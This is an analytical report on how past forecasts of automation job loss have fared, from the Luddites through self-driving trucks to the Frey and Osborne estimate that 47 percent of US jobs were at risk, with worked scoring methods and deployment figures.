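# How past forecasts of automation job loss and political backlash turned out

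## What the forecasts claimed and how to score them

Forecasts of automation job loss are predictions that machines or software will take over paid work and leave many of the people who do it without jobs, an outcome economists call technological unemployment. The forecasts often include a political backlash, in which displaced workers, or voters who fear losing their jobs too, turn against the technology, the employers or the government. People have made such predictions for some 250 years, about looms, tractors, computers, foreign call centers, robots, self-driving trucks and now artificial intelligence (AI). This report covers how often they have been right.

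The worry has recurred since at least the 1770s. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, quote Thomas Mortimer, who in 1772 wished never to see machines such as saw mills because they would put thousands of people out of useful work. English workers broke textile machinery in the Luddite riots of 1811–16 and threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo said he had changed his mind and now thought machinery could harm laborers as a class. Economists then mostly lost interest until the Great Depression, when John Maynard Keynes wrote that technical efficiency was rising faster than the economy could absorb the labor it freed. The next worry was computers. Time magazine published "The Automation Jobless" in 1961, and President Kennedy's labor secretary warned of workers on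 a "slag heap", according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old technology scares. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin compared the spread of technology to a deadly epidemic. The worry was offshoring and Chinese imports in the 2000s, robots and self-driving trucks in the 2010s (when a much-quoted estimate put 47 percent of US jobs at risk), and AI in the 2020s.

Mokyr and colleagues conclude that the predictions of widespread technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong", but add that the people who did lose their work suffered badly. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers after 1815, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, are less ready to accept that conclusion. They cite hand spinning, which employed up to 10 percent of the British population in 1770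 before machines eliminated it, causing job losses that lasted at least into the 1830s. The disagreement is partly about the evidence, which is thin for the period, and partly about what the pessimists were claiming. The pessimists were wrong if they meant that work would run out for nearly everybody, but they were right about spinning if they meant that a very large trade would vanish and leave its workers with little to replace it.

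### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is about what a machine could do, regardless of what employers then decide. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this as a failed prediction. Capability claims can be precise enough to check to the percentage point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts of AI test scores with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

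Exposure scores are also capability claims, though readers often mistake them for forecasts of job loss. They estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. The most cited scores for AI come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by an OpenAI-led team. It counts a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, would cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that these scores describe technical feasibility in about early 2023 for American occupations, and that people who reuse them often leave out those limits. ITIF's *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022) similarly grades the 47 percent figure as a forecast of jobs lost, although it was an estimate of what machines might be able to do. A Chicago Federal Reserve report, quoted in the R Street Institute's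 *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, treats exposure measures as signs of "occupational restructuring" and warns against reading them as direct forecasts of falling employment.

Adoption claims predict what employers will use and by when. Machines cost money to buy, install and maintain, and Wolters (2020) notes in *Robots, Automation, and Employment* that a company may do better to keep people on tasks it could automate where labor is cheap and demand is unpredictable. Adoption can take a very long time. Schneider and Vipond recount that sailing ships stayed in use well into the age of steam, and water remained a major source of power for American manufacturing until the end of the 19th century. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, a study by the AI company Anthropic found that language models could in theory speed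 up 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, but the company's usage data showed an effect on only 33 percent.

An employment claim predicts how many jobs will disappear, and checking it requires knowing whether it means gross or net loss. Gross loss counts the jobs removed, while net loss subtracts the jobs created over the same period. According to research by Vipond, when machines came to British bootmaking in the 19th century, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and 142,000 new ones appeared, a net loss of about 8,000. The old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs, so a forecaster who predicted their ruin and one who predicted that the trade would employ about as many people as before would both have been right.

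The date of the count also matters, because a net figure taken early can look worse than one taken later. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a 2026 paper, followed industries from 1978 and found that those more open to automation lost existing jobs early on, while the gains in newer kinds of work were too imprecise to be sure of. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) relays an estimate by The Economist that AI had created roughly one million US jobs since mid-2023, against some 200,000 layoffs. Subtracting the second figure from the first does not give the net change, because layoffs are only part of gross loss. A firm that stops hiring also removes jobs.

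Political claims are the hardest to score. "Political backlash" can mean hostile attitudes, votes, protest or law, and any of these can occur without the others. Even after a riot, people can disagree about whether machines caused it. Mokyr and colleagues think historians have greatly exaggerated the role of fear of replacement in the Luddite and Swing riots. They write that the Swing rioters were as angry about cheap Irish migrant labor as about threshing machines. Yet they also count Swing among the few cases in which political action slowed mechanization. Backlash can therefore slow the adoption that provokes it, and so may help prevent the job loss that was forecast alongside it.

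### A formula for employment

Capability, adoption and employment claims fit together in a simple model of one occupation:

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 + g)(1 − a × d)

Here *a* is the share of the occupation's work that the machine can do, *d* is the share of that work where the machine is in use by the date in question, and *g* is the growth in demand for what the occupation produces.

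In a hypothetical group of 100 clerks who process insurance claims, software can do half of the work, so a = 0.5. By the forecast date, employers use it for a tenth of that half, so d = 0.1. Software then does 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent of the work, and 95 clerks could handle the old volume of claims. But the volume also grows by 10 percent, so g = 0.1. Employment is therefore 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times its original level, which means the occupation grows by 4.5 percent even though software can do half of its work.

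The same machine has a very different effect if employers use it more widely:

| Share of automatable work where the machine is in use (d) | Change in employment if demand grows 10% | Demand growth that would keep employment level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +4.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | −17.5% | 33% |
| 1.0 | −45% | 100% |

All three rows have a = 0.5, so a forecaster could be exactly right about the technology and still get even the direction of employment wrong. The reverse is also possible, because a machine that can do a quarter of the work, and is used for a fifth of that quarter, does the same share of the work, 5 percent. A correct employment total is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

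Published forecasts differ in which of these terms they estimate. The consulting firm McKinsey forecast that automation would displace between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide from 2016 to 2030. As Wolters explains, its analysts estimated when each capability would arrive, how long it would take to develop into a marketable product, when that product would cost less than workers' wages, and how fast firms would then buy it (5 to 16 years to reach half of them). This was serious work on *a* and *d*, and the eightyfold range fairly reflects how little anyone knew about them. McKinsey then assumed that automating 10 percent of an occupation's hours removes 10 percent of its jobs. This amounts to setting *g* to zero in the formula, so the range is best read as an estimate of gross job loss.

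The model is crude. It treats demand as separate from automation, but a machine that lowers costs may also lower prices and bring in customers. An exposure score must be adjusted before it can be used as *a*, because an exposed task may still need up to half the human time it did before. The formula also covers one occupation at a time, so it misses work that does not exist yet. Mokyr and colleagues think early 19th-century economists went wrong largely because they missed such work and did not foresee that the children of handloom weavers might become telegraph operators.

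### Scoring a forecast

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of old long-range forecasts and found that most could not be scored. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 with a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Anyone with the mileage figures can score the first, but scoring the second requires deciding how many services count as "many" and whether a machine that only plays chess well is "high-IQ".

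A forecast without a date is as hard to score as one with vague terms. "Robots will replace truck drivers" can never be proved wrong, because it could still come true later. Even a precise forecast can't be scored if nobody recorded the outcome. Britain had no national unemployment statistics during the Industrial Revolution, which is one reason historians still argue about job loss in that period. Open Philanthropy gave its staff a template with the parts a usable forecast needs: a probability ("With X% confidence"), a claim with a yes-or-no answer or a numerical range, and a deadline ("by time Y").

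The confidence figure matters because being right half the time is a good record for a forecaster who said 50 percent and a poor one for a forecaster who said 90 percent. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance occur. Calibration also applies to amounts, so a forecaster who predicts 50 percent job losses and sees 5 percent is badly calibrated.

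The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. Someone who says 90 percent ten times and is right five times averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50 percent every time.

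Even a good score should be compared with the score from forecasting the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Suppose one occupation in ten shrinks sharply in a typical decade. Someone who knows only that, and gives every occupation a 10 percent chance of shrinking sharply, will get an average score of 0.09. An expert who also scores 0.09 on those occupations has done no better than the base rate.

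Many job forecasts give only amounts or scores, not probabilities. Often the useful test for these is ranking accuracy, which measures whether the forecast puts cases in the right order, even if its amounts are wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects typists to lose 60 percent of their jobs, drivers 30 percent and nurses none, and the actual losses are 12, 6 and zero percent. The predicted losses for typists and drivers are five times too large, but the order is right. The forecast would still be quite a good guide to which workers needed help, though a bad one to total unemployment.

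Political predictions are usually conditional forecasts of the form "if A happens, B will follow". A warning that truck drivers will revolt if driverless trucks take their jobs cannot be tested unless they lose those jobs. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to the job losses, and an 80 percent chance to a revolt if they occur. The forecast chance of both is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent. If the losses never come, the 80 percent forecast cannot be scored, and the lack of a revolt is not evidence that workers tolerate automation.

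### The forecasts people remember

The forecasts people still quote are a biased sample of all those made. Muehlhauser complains that writers choose a few old predictions to fit their view of long-range forecasting, listing ones that look prescient if they think it works and ones that failed badly if they think it hopeless. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions contains only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its success rate among settled forecasts is necessarily zero. Selection can also happen within a single forecast. Wolters collected a headline warning that robots might steal "as many as 800 million jobs", but the report behind that figure also included a scenario with 10 million.

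The State of AI Report, an annual review, keeps a complete record of its forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. The report grades its own forecasts, but it can't drop the failures unnoticed because the predictions are already published.

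Where no complete record exists, a researcher can at least choose forecasters for reasons other than their accuracy. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for science fiction rather than for successful predictions. He concluded that their record seems fine. The blogger Dan Luu went through past predictions in detail and judged the record of futurists quite bad overall, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, so choosing a better sample has not settled the question.

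The best graded records also cover short periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran for one to six months. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, "long-term" usually meant three to five years, and accuracy declined toward chance over that span, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Predictions of job loss commonly look ten to thirty years ahead.

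## Self-driving trucks: predicted arrival dates and actual deployment

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how hard it is to automate driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of work that would be very hard to automate. They used the case of a left turn across oncoming cars, which requires a driver to keep track of signals, pedestrians and other drivers at once. They could not see how anyone would write rules for it.

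The evidence at the time supported Levy and Murnane. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the first vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of desert from California to Nevada. According to *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine Econ Focus, 15 vehicles started, none finished, and the best went 7.5 miles. But five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year, and in 2007 six of 11 contestants completed a third contest in simulated city traffic. As a claim about capability, the book's example held up for about three years. Levy and Murnane had assumed that a programmer would need to state the rules of driving, but engineers instead had software learn much of the job from examples.

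The book was more reliable as a guide to jobs. Driverless trucks began regular commercial freight runs on US highways only in 2025, so a young person who took up trucking in 2004 because of the book would have had two decades of work.

### The forecasts of 2016 to 2018

The forecasts of mass job loss came when prototypes were good enough to show reporters. In October 2016 Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, sent a truck with about 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles down a Colorado interstate while its driver sat in the back of the cab. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran a rival start-up called Starsky Robotics, told Econ Focus that within five years a truck driving itself on an interstate would no longer be extraordinary. Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations, a trade group, did not expect the technology to get rid of the driver "anytime soon". The potential savings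 made Seltz-Axmacher's prediction easy to believe. Morgan Stanley had estimated in 2013 that self-driving trucks could cut the number of drivers by two-thirds. Even if the remaining drivers earned 50 percent more, the industry would save half its labor costs, or roughly $70 billion.

In December 2016, the Obama White House estimated that self-driving vehicles threatened at least 1.3 million, and possibly all, of the about 1.7 million heavy-truck driving jobs in the United States in 2015. When it included delivery, bus, taxi and self-employed drivers, it estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs were under threat. These figures are from *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, as reported in Ausick's *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs*.

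The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* breaks the same ranges down by occupation. Divided by the number of jobs in each occupation, they come to 80 to 100 percent for heavy trucks, 20 to 60 percent for light delivery trucks, and 30 to 40 percent for school buses. The estimate therefore seems to account for the non-driving work of delivery and school bus drivers, but hardly at all for that of heavy-truck drivers. It is an exposure estimate with no date. According to the White House report itself, the change could take "years or decades" because adoption lags behind what is technically possible.

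In a 2017 report, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body in Paris, projected that automated trucks could reduce demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030. It produced the report jointly with vehicle makers, haulage firms and transport unions. Work Truck's *Autonomous Trucks Could Kill Millions of Jobs by 2030* (2017) quotes the report's estimate that, "according to one scenario", up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million jobs could be lost. Over two million drivers could lose their jobs directly even if the prospect of automation discouraged people from entering the trade. The report also recommended a temporary permit system to control the speed of adoption, so its sponsors did not think the outcome was fixed.

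In 2017, Goldman Sachs economists forecast that drivers would lose about 25,000 jobs a month, or 300,000 a year, at the peak of the switch to self-driving vehicles. It is unclear when that peak was supposed to come, because accounts of the forecast differ. Ausick wrote that the switch would happen slowly "over the next decade", which would mean by about 2027. The Economic Policy Institute wrote that the losses would start "in about 25 years", or around 2042. Most people who repeated the monthly figure left out the date.

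In *Driverless?* (2018), Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who had written a book about long-haul truckers, drew on interviews with engineers, trucking firms and drivers to set out six ways firms might use self-driving trucks. In one, a human leads a convoy of driverless trucks. In another, the driver sleeps in the back on the highway, and in a third, staff steer the truck by remote control on local streets. Viscelli judged "exit-to-exit" automation the most likely. In this scenario, a local driver brings a trailer to a truck port beside the interstate, a driverless tractor hauls it to another port near its destination, and a second local driver takes it the rest of the way.

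Under this arrangement, humans still hitch and unhitch trailers, refuel, inspect the vehicle, handle paperwork, talk to customers, and load and unload. They also drive on city streets, which Viscelli's sources thought might take several more decades to automate. The jobs at risk are long-distance ones that involve little besides highway driving. Viscelli counted 211,000 of these at firms that fill each truck with one customer's freight, 51,000 at firms that combine several customers' freight, and 32,000 at parcel companies. The total, 294,000, is 14 percent of the 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers cited in headlines.

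Viscelli gave no date for the job losses. He also expected new local driving jobs, possibly more than the number lost, but worried about their quality. Drivers who hauled combined freight earned about $69,000 a year, while local pickup and delivery drivers earned about $36,000. This forecast could prove right even if the total number of truck drivers rose.

### What is on the road

Most of the first companies to develop self-driving trucks failed. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". The three start-ups that Econ Focus had described as testing trucks on public roads were all gone within about six years. Uber ended its truck program in 2018. Starsky closed in 2020, before the end of the five years its founder had forecast. Embark laid off most of its staff in 2023 and sold what was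 left.

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, got further. It had promised to start commercial driverless service in 2024 and started in Texas in spring 2025, according to Briefly's *Aurora will have 'hundreds' of driverless trucks on the road*. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked it to put a person back in the cab. Aurora said in May 2025 that the reason was prototype parts in the trucks. The person was there to observe while the software drove, but keeping someone in the cab for the whole trip saves no labor. Aurora counts these trips in its "driverless miles", but if a driverless truck is one that runs on public roads with no human on board, Aurora had almost none between May 2025 and July 2026.

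The trade publication Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles by autumn 2025, with five trucks. The total reached 250,000 by January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and Paxton puts it at 440,000 by June 2026. A long-haul trucker drives about 100,000 miles a year, so four truckers would have covered roughly the same distance over the same 14 months.

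In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, built on a different manufacturer's vehicles, that run without an observer. TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that on July 29 the company had 25 trucks operating, only "a handful" of them new. The day before, Paccar's chief executive had said that Paccar did not yet plan to take drivers out of its own autonomous trucks. Aurora's target was a couple of hundred trucks by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's partner Roush, which fits the equipment, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then. Going from 25 trucks to 200 in five months means adding 35 a month, which is possible if Roush approaches its target rate early enough. The haulage company Hirschbach has agreed to buy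 500 trucks.

Kodiak AI already runs trucks with empty cabs, but for an industrial customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, in the oil fields of the Permian Basin, not on the long-haul routes where forecasters expected the job losses. The Atlas fleet had 10 trucks in the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, and 37 a year later. For highways, Kodiak publishes a readiness score, the percentage of its safety case (the evidence that the trucks can operate safely) that it considers materially complete. The score was 84 percent in February 2026 and 93 percent at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and 99 percent by early November, according to Wallace's *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Kodiak assigns the score itself, and the remaining 1 percent includes checks of the primary and backup controls.

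The companies' own targets are easier to score than the forecasts of 2016 to 2018, because all of them have a deadline and half also give a number of trucks:

| Company target | When set | Outcome or latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: start commercial driverless service in 2024 | Before 2024 | Started in spring 2025; observers back within weeks |
| Aurora: launch trucks without observers by June 2026 | May 2026 | Launched in late July 2026 |
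| Aurora: more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | 25 trucks on July 29, most of them not the new model |
| Kodiak: start driverless long-haul service in the second half of 2026 | Autumn 2025 | In November 2026, still planned for the end of the year |
| Kodiak: 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2027 | By November 2026 | 37 delivered by the end of September 2026 |
| Kodiak: 5,000 driverless trucks by the end of 2029 | By November 2026 | Open |

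Aurora set the second of these targets in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and missed it by about a month. Its original launch slipped by several months, and removing the observers again took over a year. These delays are small compared with the errors of a decade ago, which suggests that the companies' current short-range targets deserve more trust than Seltz-Axmacher's did. The 2029 target deserves less. Kodiak had $114 million in cash and securities at the end of September and expected to use $42 to $44 million in the fourth quarter, so at that pace it has enough for about eight months. Its chief executive called the 5,000 trucks aggressive but realistic, and could not yet say in detail how the company would get them all built.

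### What this amounts to in jobs

Suppose there are 1,000 driverless trucks on the highways, which is one year of output at the rate Roush is aiming for. US rules limit a human driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift, while a driverless truck can run for most of the day and night, so let each one do the driving of two people:

1,000 trucks × 2 drivers = 2,000 drivers

2,000 ÷ 2,000,000 heavy-truck drivers = 0.1 percent

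The actual fleet is much smaller. Kodiak has 37 trucks and Aurora has 25. If each truck did the work of two drivers, the 62 trucks would replace 124 drivers, or 0.006 percent of the total. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes Aurora's trucks with observers and assumes that every truck runs day and night. Aurora added about 190,000 miles between January and June 2026. Even if only five trucks had driven all of those miles, each would have averaged about 90,000 miles a year, which is roughly the work of one driver.

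Driver employment rose during the years when forecasters were predicting the end of the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.68 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2015 and about 2.04 million in May 2023, an increase of roughly a fifth. The later count predates Aurora's launch, so it does not reflect any effect of driverless trucks on employment. But a few dozen trucks are too few to have noticeably changed the national total, so any rise or fall to date must have had other causes, such as freight demand or wages.

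The trucking industry forecast a shortage of drivers rather than a loss of jobs. According to Ausick, the American Trucking Associations estimated the shortage at 48,000 drivers and expected it to reach 175,000 by 2025. Such figures are hard to interpret because a shortage depends on what firms are willing to pay. Viscelli describes full-truckload companies as having fairly low wages and high turnover among new workers, and firms with such high turnover will always have vacancies. If driverless trucks arrive, these firms could also cut many jobs by hiring fewer people. Parcel and combined-freight drivers, who are older and tend to stay for a whole career, would have more to lose.

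### Where the forecasts went wrong

One error was counting the wrong people. Ausick reports Goldman as saying that self-driving trucks put as many as 3.1 million truck-driving jobs at risk. That figure is almost certainly the top of the White House range for all driving jobs, which includes some 900,000 bus drivers, taxi drivers and self-employed drivers. Only 1.68 million people drove heavy trucks, so anyone who took 3.1 million as the number of truckers at risk was too high by a factor of nearly two before making any assumption about the technology. Ausick also quotes Global Policy Solutions, which expected a rapid transition to eliminate more than four million jobs. That is more than the White House count of all driving jobs, so the group must have been using a wider definition.

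Ignoring the non-driving tasks was a bigger mistake, if Viscelli is right. In the formula for employment, *a* is the share of an occupation's work that the machine can do. For heavy trucks, the White House range implies a value between 0.8 and 1, while Viscelli's count implies about 0.14, roughly a sixth or a seventh as much. Deployment so far looks closer to Viscelli's estimate. Kodiak's first long-haul service, for IKEA, will use five trucks on a 219-mile section of the interstate between Dallas and Houston, only part of the route from the distribution center to the store.

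Too few self-driving trucks are operating to test the estimate of 294,000, which could turn out to be too low. Econ Focus listed weigh stations among the things that would keep humans in the cab, but by May 2026 Aurora was testing how its software handled them. Cheaper freight could also affect demand for local drivers. Michael Watson, a supply chain consultant, told Econ Focus that if transport costs fell, a manufacturer with two to five warehouses might open many small ones. He said this would create delivery jobs, though probably not enough to make up for the losses.

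The predicted date was by far the worst error. In the formula, *d* is the share of the automatable work where the machine is in use. Even with Viscelli's narrow count as the base, *d* in late 2026 is 124 ÷ 294,000, or about 0.04 percent. Seltz-Axmacher's five-year forecast expired in 2022, three years before Aurora's first commercial run. Costello's "anytime soon" was too vague to score properly, but anyone who relied on it in 2017 has done well so far. His comparison with airliners, which still have pilots in the cockpit, is weaker now that some trucks run with empty cabs.

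Aurora's launch came nine years after Otto's beer delivery, and the delays since then have had little to do with whether software can steer a truck down a highway. Paccar, by Aurora's account, was worried about prototype parts. Kodiak's remaining work is mostly testing and documentation. Aurora's next generation of hardware goes into production only in the second half of 2027. Better AI may shorten some of this work, especially the testing, but each truck still has to be built in a workshop. The forecasters of 2016 and 2017 saw a working prototype and assumed the hard part was done, which was a natural mistake after Levy and Murnane had been proved wrong so fast.

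### What could still come true by 2030

The International Transport Forum's date has not arrived yet. If Aurora and Kodiak both meet their targets for the end of 2026, they would have about 245 trucks between them. The table shows how fast that fleet would need to grow in each of the following four years to cause the predicted job losses in the United States by the end of 2030, assuming that each truck again replaces two drivers. For forecasts given in percentages, the calculation starts from two million drivers.

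| Forecast | US jobs lost | Driverless trucks needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Transport Forum, 70% | 1,400,000 | 700,000 | 7.3-fold |
| White House, low end for heavy trucks | 1,300,000 | 650,000 | 7.2-fold |
| International Transport Forum, 50% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 6.7-fold |
| Viscelli | 294,000 | 147,000 | 4.9-fold |

Kodiak plans to grow from 200 trucks at the end of 2027 to 5,000 two years later, a fivefold increase each year. To reach the International Transport Forum's lower figure, the industry would have to grow faster than that for four years, even as its fleet became much larger, and customers would have to be ready to replace hundreds of thousands of trucks. It is already safe to call that forecast wrong. To reach Viscelli's number, the whole industry would have to grow at about the rate Kodiak hopes for, also for four years. That is very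 unlikely by 2030, but Viscelli never gave 2030 as the date, and a loss on that scale later in the 2030s is quite possible.

The White House estimate has no deadline, so it cannot be proven wrong by 2030 either. Reaching its upper end would require trucks that can handle city streets and loading docks, and the companies are only starting to move beyond highways.

If Kodiak does reach 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, they would do the work of about 10,000 drivers, or 0.5 percent of the occupation. The effect might be noticeable at a few large employers and in some towns along the Texas interstates, but it would barely show in national employment figures. At the same ratio of two drivers per truck, Goldman's forecast peak of 300,000 jobs lost a year would require 150,000 additional trucks annually, 150 times the production rate that Roush hopes to reach by the end of 2026. That peak is due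 by about 2027 on Ausick's account of the timing, and will not happen by then, but on the Economic Policy Institute's account the forecast can't be judged until the 2040s.

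## The estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

Three years before the White House published its figures for drivers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford University, made a similar estimate for nearly the whole American workforce. They calculated that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning that computers or computer-controlled machines could take over the work. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) ranked 702 occupations from recreational therapists, the least at risk, to telemarketers, the most at risk. Heavy-truck drivers ranked 431st, with a probability of 79 percent. The 47 percent figure was already famous when a journal published the paper in 2017.

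### From 70 opinions to 702 probabilities

The calculation starts from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. Frey and Osborne matched it to 2010 employment statistics, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97 percent of the US total. No data existed on which of these occupations a computer could take over, so they relied on judgment. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task lists of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about. The 37 that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and the 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, clergy and waiters.

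To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed measurements of whatever makes a job hard to automate. They argued that three "engineering bottlenecks" would hold machines back for the next decade or two, and chose nine O*NET ratings to represent them:

| Bottleneck | What machines found hard | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Handling irregular objects in cluttered or cramped places | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
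| Creative intelligence | Producing ideas that are both new and valuable | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Negotiating, persuading and caring for people | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Most of the ratings describe how much of an ability the job requires. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly into crates requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

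The next step was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. For each occupation it works out a number *f* from the nine ratings and turns it into a probability:

probability of computerisation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of −2 gives a probability of 12 percent, 0 gives 50 percent, and 2 gives 88 percent. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which gives similar values of *f* to occupations with similar ratings, and probabilities close to 50 percent to occupations unlike any of the labelled ones.

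Frey and Osborne tested their classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent but no evidence that they were correct, because the classifier was predicting the experts' opinions rather than anything that had happened to jobs.

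The classifier then scored all 702 occupations, including the original 70, and some of its scores contradicted the experts' labels. Waiters, labeled 0, received a probability of 0.94, and surveyors, labeled 1, received 0.38. Frey and Osborne regarded such changes as corrections of likely mistakes, although they had picked the 70 occupations because they were confident about the labels.

Finally, they called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations had 47 percent of US employment, medium-risk ones 19 percent and low-risk ones 33 percent. The 47 percent includes every waiter but no hotel maids or delivery drivers, whose probability was 0.69. Nothing in the method favors 0.7 over other cut-offs, and Coelli and Borland (2019) tried several in *Behind the headline number*. With slightly different employment data, they got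 48 percent at 0.7, 64 percent at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9.

### What they claimed and how people read it

Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that machines could do all of an occupation's work (*a* = 1 in the employment formula), and left out adoption (*d*) and demand (*g*). They described the jobs in the high-risk group as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would replace, since that would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance.

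The 47 percent figure in "The Future of Employment" is not a best estimate of how many jobs machines would become able to do. It includes everyone working in occupations with a score of 0.7, even though three in ten of those occupations would turn out not to be automatable if the paper's probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

Frey and Osborne were bolder elsewhere in the paper. They wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. But a high probability that something will happen doesn't show how soon it will happen. They also noticed that few occupations had scores near the middle, and concluded that automation would come in two waves with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think this gap is much more likely to be a by-product of the method, because the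 experts had labelled about half of the occupations 1 and half 0, and a model of this type tends to push scores toward 0 and 1.

People who repeated the number mostly presented it as a prediction. By August 2019 the paper had over 4,100 citations, according to Coelli and Borland, and other researchers had applied its scores to other economies, including Germany, Japan, South Africa, Singapore and 40 developing countries. Applying the scores abroad assumes that people in the same occupation do the same work in each country. Journalists can hardly be blamed for treating the number as a prediction, because Frey and the institution where he and Osborne did the work also called it one. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) calls the 47 percent "a startling prediction about the future of work", and Frey told the New Statesman that he was confident it was "the most methodologically solid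 prediction out there".

### Problems with the labels

All 702 probabilities depend on 70 labels, so a few wrong labels could distort many of them. Coelli and Borland doubt that the machine-learning experts knew enough about some of the jobs. They point to accountants and auditors, labelled 1 (automatable), whose O*NET task list includes interviewing staff, advising management and designing accounting systems. The experts also had to assume that any data a machine needed would already exist, but gathering information is a substantial part of twelve of the thirteen professional and technical jobs they labelled automatable.

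The scores also contradict the theory behind them. If dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that need skilled hands should be safer. In Frey and Osborne's results, however, the average manual dexterity rating was 36 in high-risk occupations and only 22 in low-risk ones. The classifier had learned that originality and social skill make a job safe, and people in jobs of that kind mostly sit at desks. The theory may have been better than the labels. Coelli and Borland found that between 2013 and 2018, employment in jobs with the lowest dexterity requirements grew about 6 percentage points less than in jobs with middling ones. (Jobs with the highest requirements did no better than the middle group, so the evidence is only suggestive.)

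### Scoring tasks instead of occupations

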